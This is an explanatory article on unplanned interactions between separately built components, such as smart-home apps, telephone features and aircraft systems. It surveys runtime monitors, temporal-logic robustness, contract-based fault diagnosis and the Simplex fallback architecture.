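# Runtime control of unplanned interactions between autonomous components, and the failures it misses

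## How separately built components interfere with one another

Engineers often assemble large systems, such as cars, hospital wards, telephone networks and houses full of networked appliances, from parts that different people built at different times and for different purposes. Each part may do its own job well and still interfere with the others, because its designer did not know what would be running beside it. Engineers use analysis and testing to look for harmful combinations before a system goes into service. They also use runtime control, which means adding mechanisms that monitor and correct the system while it operates. The main argument for runtime control is that the earlier analysis can miss a lot, even in a small system.

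### A fire and a leak in one house

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) gives an example of two apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform. A fire controller opens a valve to feed the sprinklers when there is smoke and the heat reaches a set level. A leak controller closes the main water valve when a moisture sensor detects water, to limit the damage from a burst pipe. If a fire starts, the sprinklers come on and water collects on the floor. The moisture sensor detects the water, so the leak controller closes the main valve, and the sprinklers run dry while the fire is still burning.

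Nothing malfunctions in this sequence. The two controllers satisfy the following rules throughout:

- Fire controller: when there is smoke and the temperature is above the threshold, turn on the sprinklers.
- Leak controller: when there is water on the floor, close the main valve.

Each rule is a specification, a written statement of what a component or system must do and under what conditions. A component is a hardware or software part of a system that was built for its own purpose and can act without being told each step. An interaction is any effect of one component on another, through messages, shared resources or the physical world. Here the effect travels through a wet floor and a shared pipe, and the controllers exchange no messages. Engineers use the term feature interaction when two or more functions each work on their own but interfere with each other when combined.

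Celik and colleagues found the conflict with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach. They used it to check that the sprinklers activate in a fire, and it returned the sequence above as a violation. Nine of the 65 real apps they tested violated at least one of 35 properties on their own. Combining apps exposed eleven more violations that no app showed in isolation.

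Mazhar, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAVERICK* that the right response is to ignore the flooding until the fire is out. Giving the fire controller priority is one of several ways to settle such conflicts. They also note that the leak controller may run on another company's service, where the householder cannot inspect or change its code. Or someone may have closed the water main by hand for maintenance and forgotten to reopen it, in which case the sprinklers get no water whatever the software does.

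In *Leak sensor with delayed action*, a thread on the SmartThings users' forum, the owner of a new automatic shut-off realised unaided that it would probably cut off the fire sprinklers too. The owner proposed waiting 5 to 10 minutes before closing the valve, long enough to put out a small fire. A reply suggested giving the sprinklers their own branch of pipe and putting the automatic valve only on the household branch. A person who thinks about these two devices together can see the problem and fix it, but it is hard to know which pairs to think about.

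### How verified parts still fail together

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gives two ways a system can fail even after engineers have verified its components and every property they required of the whole.

Some failures come from a requirement nobody wrote down. The engineers proved properties P, Q and R, but the system violates another property, S, that they would have wanted had they thought of it. Trying to verify S would have exposed the failure. A specification that omits S is weak, meaning that some unacceptable behaviour still satisfies it. People overlook S partly because stating it may require words that appear in no component's specification. Rushby cites Black and Koopman's observation that "collision" belongs in the top-level safety goal of a self-driving car but has no meaning for its brakes, steering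 or accelerator. In *Trustworthy Self-Integrating Systems*, Rushby (2016) describes a surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine that may each be safe alone, but the laser can start a fire in the enriched oxygen from the anaesthesia machine.

The other way involves a third component. In Rushby's notation:

A || B ⊢ P

A || C ⊢ Q

A || B || C ⊬ P

The double bar means "running together with". The symbol ⊢ means that the combination on its left guarantees the property on its right, and the struck-out version means that it does not. In the house, let A be the water supply with its main valve, B the fire controller and C the leak controller. P is "water reaches a fire" and Q is "a leak does not flood the house". The supply and the fire controller together guarantee P, and the supply and the leak controller together guarantee Q. When all three run together, P fails, although C is doing exactly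 what Q requires.

The proof of P relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else would close the main during a fire. The assumption held while A and B were alone, but installing C made it false. The failure therefore doesn't contradict the mathematical rule that adding a premise never invalidates a theorem. Rushby calls such cases unanticipated interactions, or overlooked assumptions, and says they are why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

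The two kinds overlap. If nobody in the house had ever written P down, the same dry sprinklers would count as a case of a missing requirement. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Avoiding a missing requirement means thinking more about what people want from the whole system, while avoiding a missed interaction means thinking more about which parts of it can affect each other.

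Assume/guarantee reasoning is an established method for making such assumptions explicit. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes how engineers prove that component A guarantees property p if its environment guarantees q, and that component B guarantees q if its environment guarantees p. When A and B are each other's environment, the pair guarantees both properties, under certain technical conditions. But two makers who have never heard of each other would need luck or unusual foresight to choose assumptions and guarantees that fit together.

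### Why nobody can check every combination

Checking every combination of components before switching the system on is impractical for all but small systems. A system of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples and 2ⁿ subsets in total. Twenty components therefore give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets. An engineer who spent one hour on each pair would finish in about five weeks, but checking every subset at the same pace would take more than 500 working years.

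Most of those combinations are surely harmless, so the figure measures the work of ruling out interference and is a poor guide to how much interference there is. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examines eight common telephone features, such as Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling. Of their 28 pairs, 20 had interactions that the telephone industry had needed to specify, 37 interactions in all. Telephone features interact often because they all modify the same call and the caller has only a few signals to control it. For example, Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling both use the "flash", a brief press of the hook, so the network usually disables one while the other is active. Twenty household devices would probably interfere less often, but only checking them would confirm it.

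Subsets also leave out timing. Ten events can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and some failures depend on the order or on two events coinciding. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a feature called Call ASAP, which waits until two busy people are both free and then rings them both. Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other. When their phones fall idle, both copies of the feature start dialling at about the same moment, each blocks the other, and both set a timer and try again. They can keep failing this way while both phones are idle. A list of distinct components would not include this pair, because it consists of two copies of the same feature.

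Adding one component can also cause interference abruptly. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* analyses routers, the machines that direct network traffic, each of which sends out updates at regular intervals. These updates can gradually become synchronised, but the network's shift to that behaviour is sudden. In general, adding a single router turns completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic, so tests run before adding that router would have given little warning.

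A system can also be disrupted by something that an inventory of its components would probably not include, such as another company's update schedule. In 2007 a Windows update made huge numbers of computers restart at about the same time. Many of them were also carrying traffic for Skype, the internet telephone service, which then relied on its users' own machines. Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues (2016) describe in *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime* how a flood of log-in requests hit a network short of resources. The chain reaction disrupted Skype's automatic recovery routines, and the service was out for about two days.

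### Where the idea came from

Telephone companies were the first to meet this problem, after computer-controlled switches arrived in the 1960s and made it easy to sell optional features, which different teams wrote over many years. In a typical case described by Zave, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb, but Carol's phone rings anyway because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. Zave defines feature interaction more broadly than usual, to include helpful combinations. For instance, a doctor who calls patients from home can have the practice number appear as the caller's identity, so that returned calls reach the doctor wherever they are. Banning all interactions would remove much of the benefit people buy features for.

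The sociologist Charles Perrow encountered a similar problem when he studied industrial accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarise his two measures. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow argued that systems with both will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people should not build them where an accident would be catastrophic.

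Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, with good reason. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. But engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling, and they can limit harm without predicting every cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. Air traffic control stays safe largely because its designers split the sky into sectors with few links between them and left ample space between aircraft. The two proposals on the SmartThings forum use the same approach. A ten-minute delay loosens the coupling between leak and sprinkler, and a separate pipe removes it. Dulac and colleagues also correct Perrow's emphasis on failed parts, noting that components can cause accidents together even when each is working correctly.

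In computing, the argument for moving the problem to runtime came from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003). They argued that as systems grow more connected and varied, architects become less able to anticipate and design the interactions among components, and must leave them for the running system to handle. Human administrators would soon be unable to keep up as well. They therefore proposed systems that manage themselves, with people supplying only high-level goals. Jeffrey Mogul's 2006 survey, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, collected cases of computer systems behaving in ways that were hard to predict from their components. Rushby notes that most of these cases involve lost performance or unfairness between users, and few are outright failures. Mogul called for a catalogue of such misbehaviour and its causes, and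 for methods to detect, predict and reduce it.

### Whether "emergent" means more than "unexpected"

Emergent misbehaviour is a failure of the whole system that nobody could predict from its parts, their known interactions and its design. Some readers doubt that the term is useful. Reviewing Mogul's paper for a graduate seminar at Brown University, Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, objected that ants and drivers act without any view of the whole, but software has an architect who generally does have one. On this view, an architect who fails to predict what the software will do has simply built a buggy system. Another reviewer, James Tavares, added that the category would keep shrinking as programmers learned from experience.

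Rushby partly agrees. Philosophers distinguish strong emergence, where the behaviour of the whole acts back on the parts, from weak emergence, where the behaviour of the whole can be computed only by simulating it. Rushby suspects that talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance", and observes that what looks emergent depends on the theory being used. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until the model includes the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones must brake, and then the model produces them. Rushby says these failures are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, but allows that treating them as a separate kind may help in complicated settings.

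That seems about right. Gomez's objection is strong against a single program with a single designer, but much weaker against the house or the Skype failure, where no designer had a view of the whole system. Tavares's point is correct but matters little. Anyone who has read about the sprinkler conflict can now predict it, but it would still catch a household that hadn't. "Emergent" describes what the people responsible knew at the time, and the word is usable in that sense.

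### Three responses, and what partitioning leaves behind

If ignorance is the cause, Rushby sees three possible responses: reducing the ignorance, eliminating or controlling the interactions it hides, or building systems that adapt to its consequences.

Reducing unplanned interactions means searching systematically for hazards and unstated assumptions, which can be surprising even in very small designs. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby examines a self-checking pair, a standard safety device in which two identical processors compute the same function f and a checker shuts the pair down if their answers differ. The pair is well known to fail if both processors go wrong in the same way. Rushby used a model checker to look for any other case in which the pair gives a wrong answer without shutting down, added an assumption to exclude each case it found, and ran it again. The process ended with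 four assumptions. In one of the excluded cases, both processors work correctly, but the part that distributes the input sends them two different wrong values, y and z, for which f(y) happens to equal f(z). The answers match, so the checker passes the wrong answer on. The fix is for each processor to send the checker its input along with its output.

Such a search covers only what somebody put in the model, so if a model of two apps leaves out the floor, the search cannot find that the apps might flood it. Rushby (2017), in *Automated Integration of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems*, proposed that industries build shared models of physical hazards, so that a laser and an anaesthesia machine could automatically search for the fire risk when they first connect. Rushby then knew of nobody who had automated hazard analysis in this way.

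Aircraft designers have gone furthest in eliminating unplanned interactions. The autopilot and the flight management system once had separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the other system but could not stop it from computing. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers and use partitioning to restore that separation. A small supervising program on each processor prevents one application from overwriting another's memory or monopolising the processor. Extra devices on the network limit when, or how fast, each component may transmit. Engineers use a configuration of many megabytes to specify which software runs in which partition and which exchanges are allowed.

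Partitioning closes off whole pathways, so nobody has to list the harmful things that might travel along them. As far as shared computing resources are concerned, properties that held before a new component arrived still hold, which removes much of the counting problem. A component can still send bad data over a permitted channel. Monitors and wrappers, which are software placed around a component to restrict what it takes in or sends out, can often turn such a malfunction into a simple loss of function, which a system with backups handles better.

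Partitioning would not stop the two controllers from interfering through the wet floor. The fire would end the same way if they ran on separate computers with no network between them. In a partitioned aircraft, every memory access and transmission passes through a gate that an engineer configured, but water, heat and movement do not. Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In 2000, debris from a burst tyre struck the wing of a Concorde on take-off, a tank ruptured, and the aircraft crashed. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) gives a domestic example, in which one app starts a robot vacuum cleaner when the owner leaves, a motion sensor detects the vacuum, and a second app responds by unlocking the patio door. Builders can block a physical path, as they do with the separate sprinkler pipe, but generally only after someone has noticed it.

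Adaptation is meant to handle interactions along paths that nobody has noticed. Engineers give components goals instead of fixed instructions, and the components adjust to one another as conditions change. Rushby warns that this can make the whole system harder to design, because intelligent components may frustrate its purposes, and cites the pilots' actions on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to greatly magnify any mistake people made in stating the goals, and they expected such mistakes to be very hard to trace. They concluded that engineers must both get the goals right and make sure that the system behaves reasonably when the goals are wrong.

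## Monitoring components and their assumptions while they run

Most runtime controls depend on a runtime monitor, a program that watches a running system and reports when the system violates a stated property or assumption. Its designer has to decide which signals it reads, which property it checks, what form its verdict takes and what happens after it reports a violation.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) lists satellite positioning, barometers, accelerometers, gyroscopes and thermometers as sources of signals on a drone. Most drones also log their flight data, which a program on board or at the ground station can read during the flight. A monitor could check a simple property, such as whether the drone stays at least 5 metres up. In the simplest case, as Leucker explains in the magazine *ERCIM News*, the verdict is yes or no, but a monitor can also output the probability that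 the property holds. The response may be a log entry, a warning to the operator, a restart, or a switch to a simpler and safer controller.

### Measuring how close a property is to failing

Engineers usually generate monitors automatically from written properties, so they need a notation precise enough for a program to translate. Signal Temporal Logic is a common choice for machines that act in the physical world. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) explain it using a drone as an example in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*.

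A signal is a quantity that changes over time, such as altitude. The basic statement in the logic is that some function of the signals is greater than zero, so "above 5 metres" becomes "altitude − 5 > 0". Engineers combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not", and use two operators to specify when they hold. "Always[a,b]" means that a statement is true at every moment between a and b seconds from now, and "Eventually[a,b]" means that it is true at least once in that window.

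The logic also provides a robustness value, a number for how far a recorded behaviour satisfies a property (positive) or violates it (negative). The value of a complicated property comes from the values of its parts:

- For "f > 0", the value at time t is f(t) itself.
- For "not φ", it is minus the value of φ.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "φ or ψ" the larger.
- For "always[a,b] φ", it is the lowest value φ has in the window.
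- For "eventually[a,b] φ", it is the highest value φ has in the window.

Suppose the drone must stay above 5 metres from 0 to 2 seconds, and it records altitudes of 6.0, 3.0 and 5.5 metres at 0, 1 and 2 seconds. Subtracting 5 gives 1.0, −2.0 and 0.5. The "always" operator takes the lowest of these, so the robustness value is −2, which means the drone's lowest recorded altitude was 2 metres below the limit.

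An engineer can also set the monitor to use this number to warn before a violation, for example when a drone's margin has shrunk from 3 metres to 0.4. But this way of scoring, which *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes as the most common in testing and monitoring, ignores how long a violation lasts. Over an hour's flight, a drone that dips to 3 metres for an instant gets the same −2 as one that cruises at 3 metres throughout. And if a property combines altitude in metres with battery charge in per cent, the smaller number decides the result, even if the other matters more, unless the engineer rescales them first.

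A property's time bounds determine whether a monitor can ever report a violation. No recording, however long, can show that "water eventually reaches the sprinklers" has been violated, because the water may still come. *Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008) cites several analyses showing that monitoring can enforce only properties of the form "nothing bad happens". Adding a deadline usually solves the problem. For example, changing "the fuel pumps run at some point" to "the fuel pumps run at least once an hour" lets a monitor detect a violation.

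For the house whose leak controller cuts off its sprinklers, a suitable property might be that whenever there is a fire, the sprinkler pipe reaches a pressure of 1 bar within 30 seconds. If the leak controller closes the main four minutes into the fire and the pressure drops, the monitor reports a violation at four and a half minutes. The monitor does not need any information about the leak controller or the wet floor. A shorter deadline would trigger the alarm sooner, but if the pipe takes 20 seconds to fill, a 10-second deadline would cause a false alarm at the start of every fire.

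### What to check

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby lists several things that a monitor can check. The table applies them to the house.

| What the monitor checks | Example in the house | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Output against a system requirement | Water reaches the sprinklers during a fire | What people want from the whole system |
| An assumption that a component relies on | The main valve is open | What the component's designer took for granted |
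| The order of messages | The valve receives "close" only after a leak alarm | The agreed sequence of messages |
| Access to resources | Only approved apps may operate the valve | Who may do what |

Engineers can check the order of messages with an interface automaton, a small state machine that records which messages a component may send and receive at each point in an exchange. Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced these automata in 2001. Reference monitors, which check each attempt to use a resource against a set of permissions, go back to a 1972 US Air Force study of computer security. Neither would flag the leak controller in the house, because it has permission to close the valve and sends its messages in the right order.

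Rushby expects little benefit from monitoring the components of critical software against their own specifications. Developers have already tested the components thoroughly against those requirements, and a system can fail even when every component meets them.

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London was over Europe when two engines stopped. The tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the pumping of fuel between tanks, and whichever was "healthiest" controlled the output. Both had known faults, and the one in control could not transmit on the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed.

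Monitoring the computers against their requirements would not have exposed this, because the fault lay in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, a property drawn from the safety argument for the whole fuel system. Such a monitor could have triggered an alarm early in the flight.

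### Assumptions, and which component to blame

The sprinkler-pressure monitor raises no alarm until there is a fire. A monitor on the assumption "the main valve is open" would raise one as soon as anything closed the valve, including a householder who shut it for maintenance and forgot. Assumption monitors matter most for unplanned interactions, which typically cause damage by breaking such an assumption. To set up these monitors, the designer needs to list only the design's assumptions, and not every future component that might break them, which would be impossible.

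Rushby writes the structure as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The design S satisfies the requirement R if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, so each assumption is a candidate for monitoring. A violation isn't always dangerous. For example, a closed water main is harmless when there is no fire. Sensible responses therefore range from logging the violation to immediate repair.

In practice, the list of assumptions is often poor. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Researchers in the field rarely state assumptions in a precise, testable form. They often underspecify assumptions about sensing and perception, and seldom make those about neural networks explicit. The survey included only papers that offered formal guarantees, so assumptions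 are probably stated even less well for ordinary commercial products.

Some assumptions are clear but hard to check. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to almost random data. The unit supplying the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty. A monitor for that assumption would have had to identify faulty accelerometers, and Rushby remarks that if this could always be done, fault tolerance would be easy.

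*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) gives a smaller example, a tiny wall-following drone that keeps hitting the walls although its developers find no fault in the implementation. One of their assumptions is that the drone's estimate of its own position stays accurate. A monitor can test this only by checking the estimate against an independent measurement.

Where direct checks are impossible, Rushby suggests checking that the software behaves as it did in testing. Engineers record the paths the program takes and the relationships among its variables during tests, and the monitor flags any departure from them. They shouldn't derive the expected behavior from the program's code, as security tools often do, because it would then reflect any mistaken assumption in the code. A departure may indicate a real error or just a situation that nobody tested, so logging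 it is often the best response.

When an assumption fails, the system must identify which component to act against. Rushby suggests treating the component that broke the assumption as failed, but adds "or self?" in brackets. In the house, the first option means overruling the leak controller, and the second means giving up on the sprinklers.

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) identifies faulty components by giving each component a contract, a pair of assumptions and guarantees. The contract is idle if the assumptions are false, active if the assumptions and guarantees both hold, and failed if the assumptions hold but the guarantees don't. The component is at fault only in the last case.

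In one of their examples, component 1 receives a number i between 0 and 2 and must produce an output o such that o + i ≤ 3. Component 2 assumes that o ≤ 5 and must produce o′ such that o + 2o′ ≥ 6. Together they guarantee that i − 2o′ ≤ −3. Suppose a log shows i = 1 and o′ = 1.5. Then i − 2o′ is −2, which violates the guarantee. If o was 3, component 1 is at fault, because o + i is 4, while component 2 met its requirement with o + 2o′ = 6. If o was 2, component 1 met its requirement, but component 2 reached only 5. Since i and o′ are the same in both cases, engineers need the internal value o to tell them apart.

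Graebener and colleagues extended the software tool Pacti to find which of these internal conditions bear on a given failure, so that engineers don't have to check them all. Their method misses a faulty component until the fault causes the whole system to break a guarantee. In the house, it would probably not identify any component as faulty. The fire controller's contract would be idle, because the main is closed, and the leak controller's would be active. An idle contract during a fire is still useful, because it identifies which assumption failed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contract checks to language-model agents as they work, and also separates failed assumptions from broken guarantees.

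### Detecting interactions among three or more features

Some conflicts arise only when three or more features are active, and engineers cannot check every combination in advance. But a running system has only one combination of active features and one set of conditions at any moment, so a monitor has a single case to check. *Run-time monitoring of self-adaptive systems to detect N-way feature interactions* (DeVries and Cheng, 2018) addresses this kind of detection for systems that reconfigure themselves. *Using Formal Analysis and Search-based Techniques* (DeVries, 2017) describes one such detector, Thoosa, in detail.

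The designer supplies a goal model, a tree that breaks a broad goal (such as maintaining the brake system) into individual requirements. Each feature has preconditions that define when it should be active and postconditions that define what it should achieve. Thoosa converts the tree into C++ code that checks these conditions against the system's current values and identifies each feature that fails because of a conflict. According to DeVries, earlier runtime detectors reported only that a conflict existed.

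DeVries tried Thoosa on a model of a car's brakes, based partly on problems with the 2010 Toyota Prius. The driver presses the pedal with a force of 0.35, and one feature turns this into a brake command of 0.35. A second feature, standard braking, sets the friction brakes to the full 0.35. A third, regenerative braking, which recovers energy for the battery, sets the friction brakes to 20% of the command, or 0.07, and supplies the other 0.28 itself. The friction brakes cannot be at both settings, and Thoosa reported that standard braking had failed when DeVries set them to 0.07 and that regenerative braking had failed when they were set to 0.35.

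The top-level goal still counted as satisfied both times, because it required only one of the two braking features to succeed. DeVries therefore considers it enough to record the conflict. That seems too lenient in the second case. If the friction and regenerative forces combine, the car brakes with a force of 0.63, which is 80% more than the driver asked for. A top-level goal that limited the total force would have exposed the excess.

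The test is weak evidence that runtime detection works on the road. DeVries's own design-time tool had already found both conflicts, and the inputs were simulated. The results confirm that the generated code recognises known conflicts, but include no rate of missed conflicts or false alarms. The designer must also write the goal model and mark which readings are up to date. A later paper, *Towards the Detection of Partial Feature Interactions* (2019), goes beyond pass-or-fail results to look for trade-offs in which each conflicting feature gets part of what it requires.

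### Late, false and missing alarms

A monitor can miss a violation that begins and ends between two sensor readings, as DeVries notes of Thoosa. It can also make errors when a system runs on several machines whose clocks disagree. A property such as "the two drones stay 5 metres apart" compares positions at the same instant. If the drones' clocks differ by a tenth of a second and one drone is flying at 20 metres per second, a monitor that ignores the difference will misplace that drone by 2 metres, and may miss a violation or report one that never happened. The usual definition of Signal Temporal Logic measures all signals against one global clock. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) addresses systems that have no such clock.

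Other properties are hard to express using any simple signal. For example, no obvious threshold on a robot arm's joint angles captures "the cup is upright on the shelf". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use a learned model to convert observations into lists of numbers called embeddings. The monitor then checks how close the current embedding is to those of reference observations. In several robot-manipulation environments, its verdicts closely matched the true state. However, the monitor depends on the learned model and inherits its errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the more general point that engineers can verify some properties in advance that a monitor cannot directly check at runtime.

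False alarms can be dangerous when the response is automatic. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The rates were real, but the monitor's designers had considered such rates implausible and taken them as a sign of a faulty data bus, so the system reset the bus, which blanked the displays.

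Efforts to avoid false alarms can also suppress real ones. The A340 that ran short of fuel had a separate device that could warn of low levels, but the flight warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. The accident investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

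A monitor is itself a component, so it can also cause unplanned interactions. Galois (2011), a software company, lists what a monitor for an embedded system must avoid: changing the behaviour or timing of the software it watches, giving false alarms, using up the available space, weight or power, and forcing engineers to recertify the original software. Monitors also go out of date when requirements change, and restarting one to update it leaves the system unwatched in the meantime. Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, avoid that gap by updating monitors while they run, which was over five times faster than replacing and restarting them.

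### Certifying software for conditions nobody foresaw

Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, points out that accidents in which an aircraft goes out of control, and the events that lead to them, are rare and unanticipated. Software meant to deal with these events must work correctly when they occur and must not cause new malfunctions on other flights. Routine operation gives regulators very little evidence that the software will work in an emergency.

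Regulators have traditionally certified aircraft software by checking that its developers followed prescribed steps and tests. Rushby prefers a safety case, which sets out claims about safety, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two. Writing out the argument exposes its assumptions, and engineers can then generate monitors for the assumptions and the safety claims. Part of the verification then happens at runtime, an approach Rushby calls "just-in-time certification". *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* proposes that such monitors could also determine when a system enters an adaptive mode.

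That means relying heavily on the monitor. If a second program is added as a safeguard and each program fails on one demand in a thousand, the two will generally fail together on more than one demand in a million. Experiments with separately developed programs have found that their failures are not independent, and a demand that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the other.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking instead how likely it is that the second safeguard will never fail. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and someone might reasonably claim that its design contains no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect",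 meaning that there is some probability that it will never fail however long it runs.

For a complex system A watched by a simple monitor B, the reasoning is:

P(A fails and B misses it) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The inequality holds because only an imperfect monitor can miss a failure, and even an imperfect one may catch a given failure. The two probabilities can be multiplied if their values are known, because knowing whether B contains a fault would then not help predict whether A will fail in the next hour. Suppose A fails dangerously once in a million hours and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Undetected dangerous failures then occur at most once in a billion hours, which is about the limit that aviation rules set for catastrophic failures.

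This approach is well suited to unforeseen conditions. A failure rate measured in tests applies only to conditions like those tested, but a monitor that really is perfect gives the right verdict even in untested conditions, as long as its inputs are sound.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is much harder to defend than the multiplication. A given program either contains a fault or it doesn't, so running it can't measure the probability. Littlewood and Rushby interpret the figure as the share of programs from a particular development process that would be imperfect. Assessors would have to judge it from formal proofs, tests and the simplicity of the design. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later examined channels that are only "quasi-perfect".

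Shared equipment can also undo the benefit. If A and B rely on the same sensor, the rate of failures due to that sensor has to be added separately:

undetected failure rate ≤ M + P(B is imperfect) × (failure rate of A)

M is the rate at which shared parts cause undetected failures. If M is one failure per ten million hours, the total in the example above is about a hundred times higher than before, and improving the monitor's code would make almost no difference. False alarms need a separate estimate, because the monitor alone can cause them. A modest claim of perfection is enough if a false fuel warning only sends the pilots to a checklist, but the claim must be far stronger if a false alarm triggers an automatic reset that blanks the instruments.

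Perfection in this sense covers only the property the engineers chose. On Flight 903 the monitor did what its designers specified, but an implausible roll rate was a poor sign of a faulty bus. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there. They suggest the designers should have considered a fault-tolerant bus, or checksums that would let the receiving equipment detect corrupted data directly.

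## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

When an alarm sounds, people may have too little time to stop a car or pull an aircraft out of a dive. Engineers therefore often connect the monitor to a fallback controller, a simple, well-checked controller that takes over when the main one is about to move the system out of its safe region. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which came from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s.

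### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has a main controller, a fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. The main controller does the everyday work and needs no proof of safety. It may be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot. The fallback does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. In the standard version, engineers verify both the fallback and the decision module before the system goes into service.

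Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system out of trouble indefinitely. The decision module repeats these steps, often many times a second:

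1. Read the current state and the command that the main controller proposes.
2. Predict the state that this command would produce by the next cycle.
3. If that state is in the safe set, pass the command on.
4. If it is not, use the fallback's command instead.

A system that starts in the safe set stays there, because step 3 lets through only commands that keep it inside and the set is defined so that the fallback also keeps it inside. This proof assumes nothing about the main controller, so it still holds if another component sends that controller bad data or a software update changes how it behaves. This makes Simplex useful against unplanned interactions.

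Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and the fallback is full braking at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The distance it needs is:

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The switch must therefore come at 50 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that the decision module also needs a margin for the time between checks. If the module checks every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so a rule that uses only the current position should switch at 52 metres.

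If another component has cut the available braking to 4 m/s², perhaps to protect an overheating part, the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. The rule still waits until the obstacle is 50 metres away, so the car hits it at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The decision module and the fallback both worked as specified, and the proof was correct for the original brakes. Simplex protects against unexpected behaviour by the main controller, but not against interactions that change the brakes, the sensors or anything else the fallback depends on.

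One remedy is to plan for the worst brakes and always switch at 60 metres. The car then brakes earlier than necessary when its brakes work well, and the designer still has to guess how bad the brakes could get. Another remedy is an adaptive fallback. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a version called L1-Simplex, whose fallback estimates bounded changes in the system and compensates for them. Such a fallback could press harder on a weak brake, but only up to the force the brake can still produce.

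In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate safe regions in advance for many sets of conditions, then construct the one that fits the current conditions as the system runs. In their tests, a path-following robot stayed safe when they injected faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. A car built this way could use the 50-metre rule when its brakes are good and the 60-metre rule when they are weak. But it would need a measurement of its braking capacity, so someone would have to anticipate that braking might vary.

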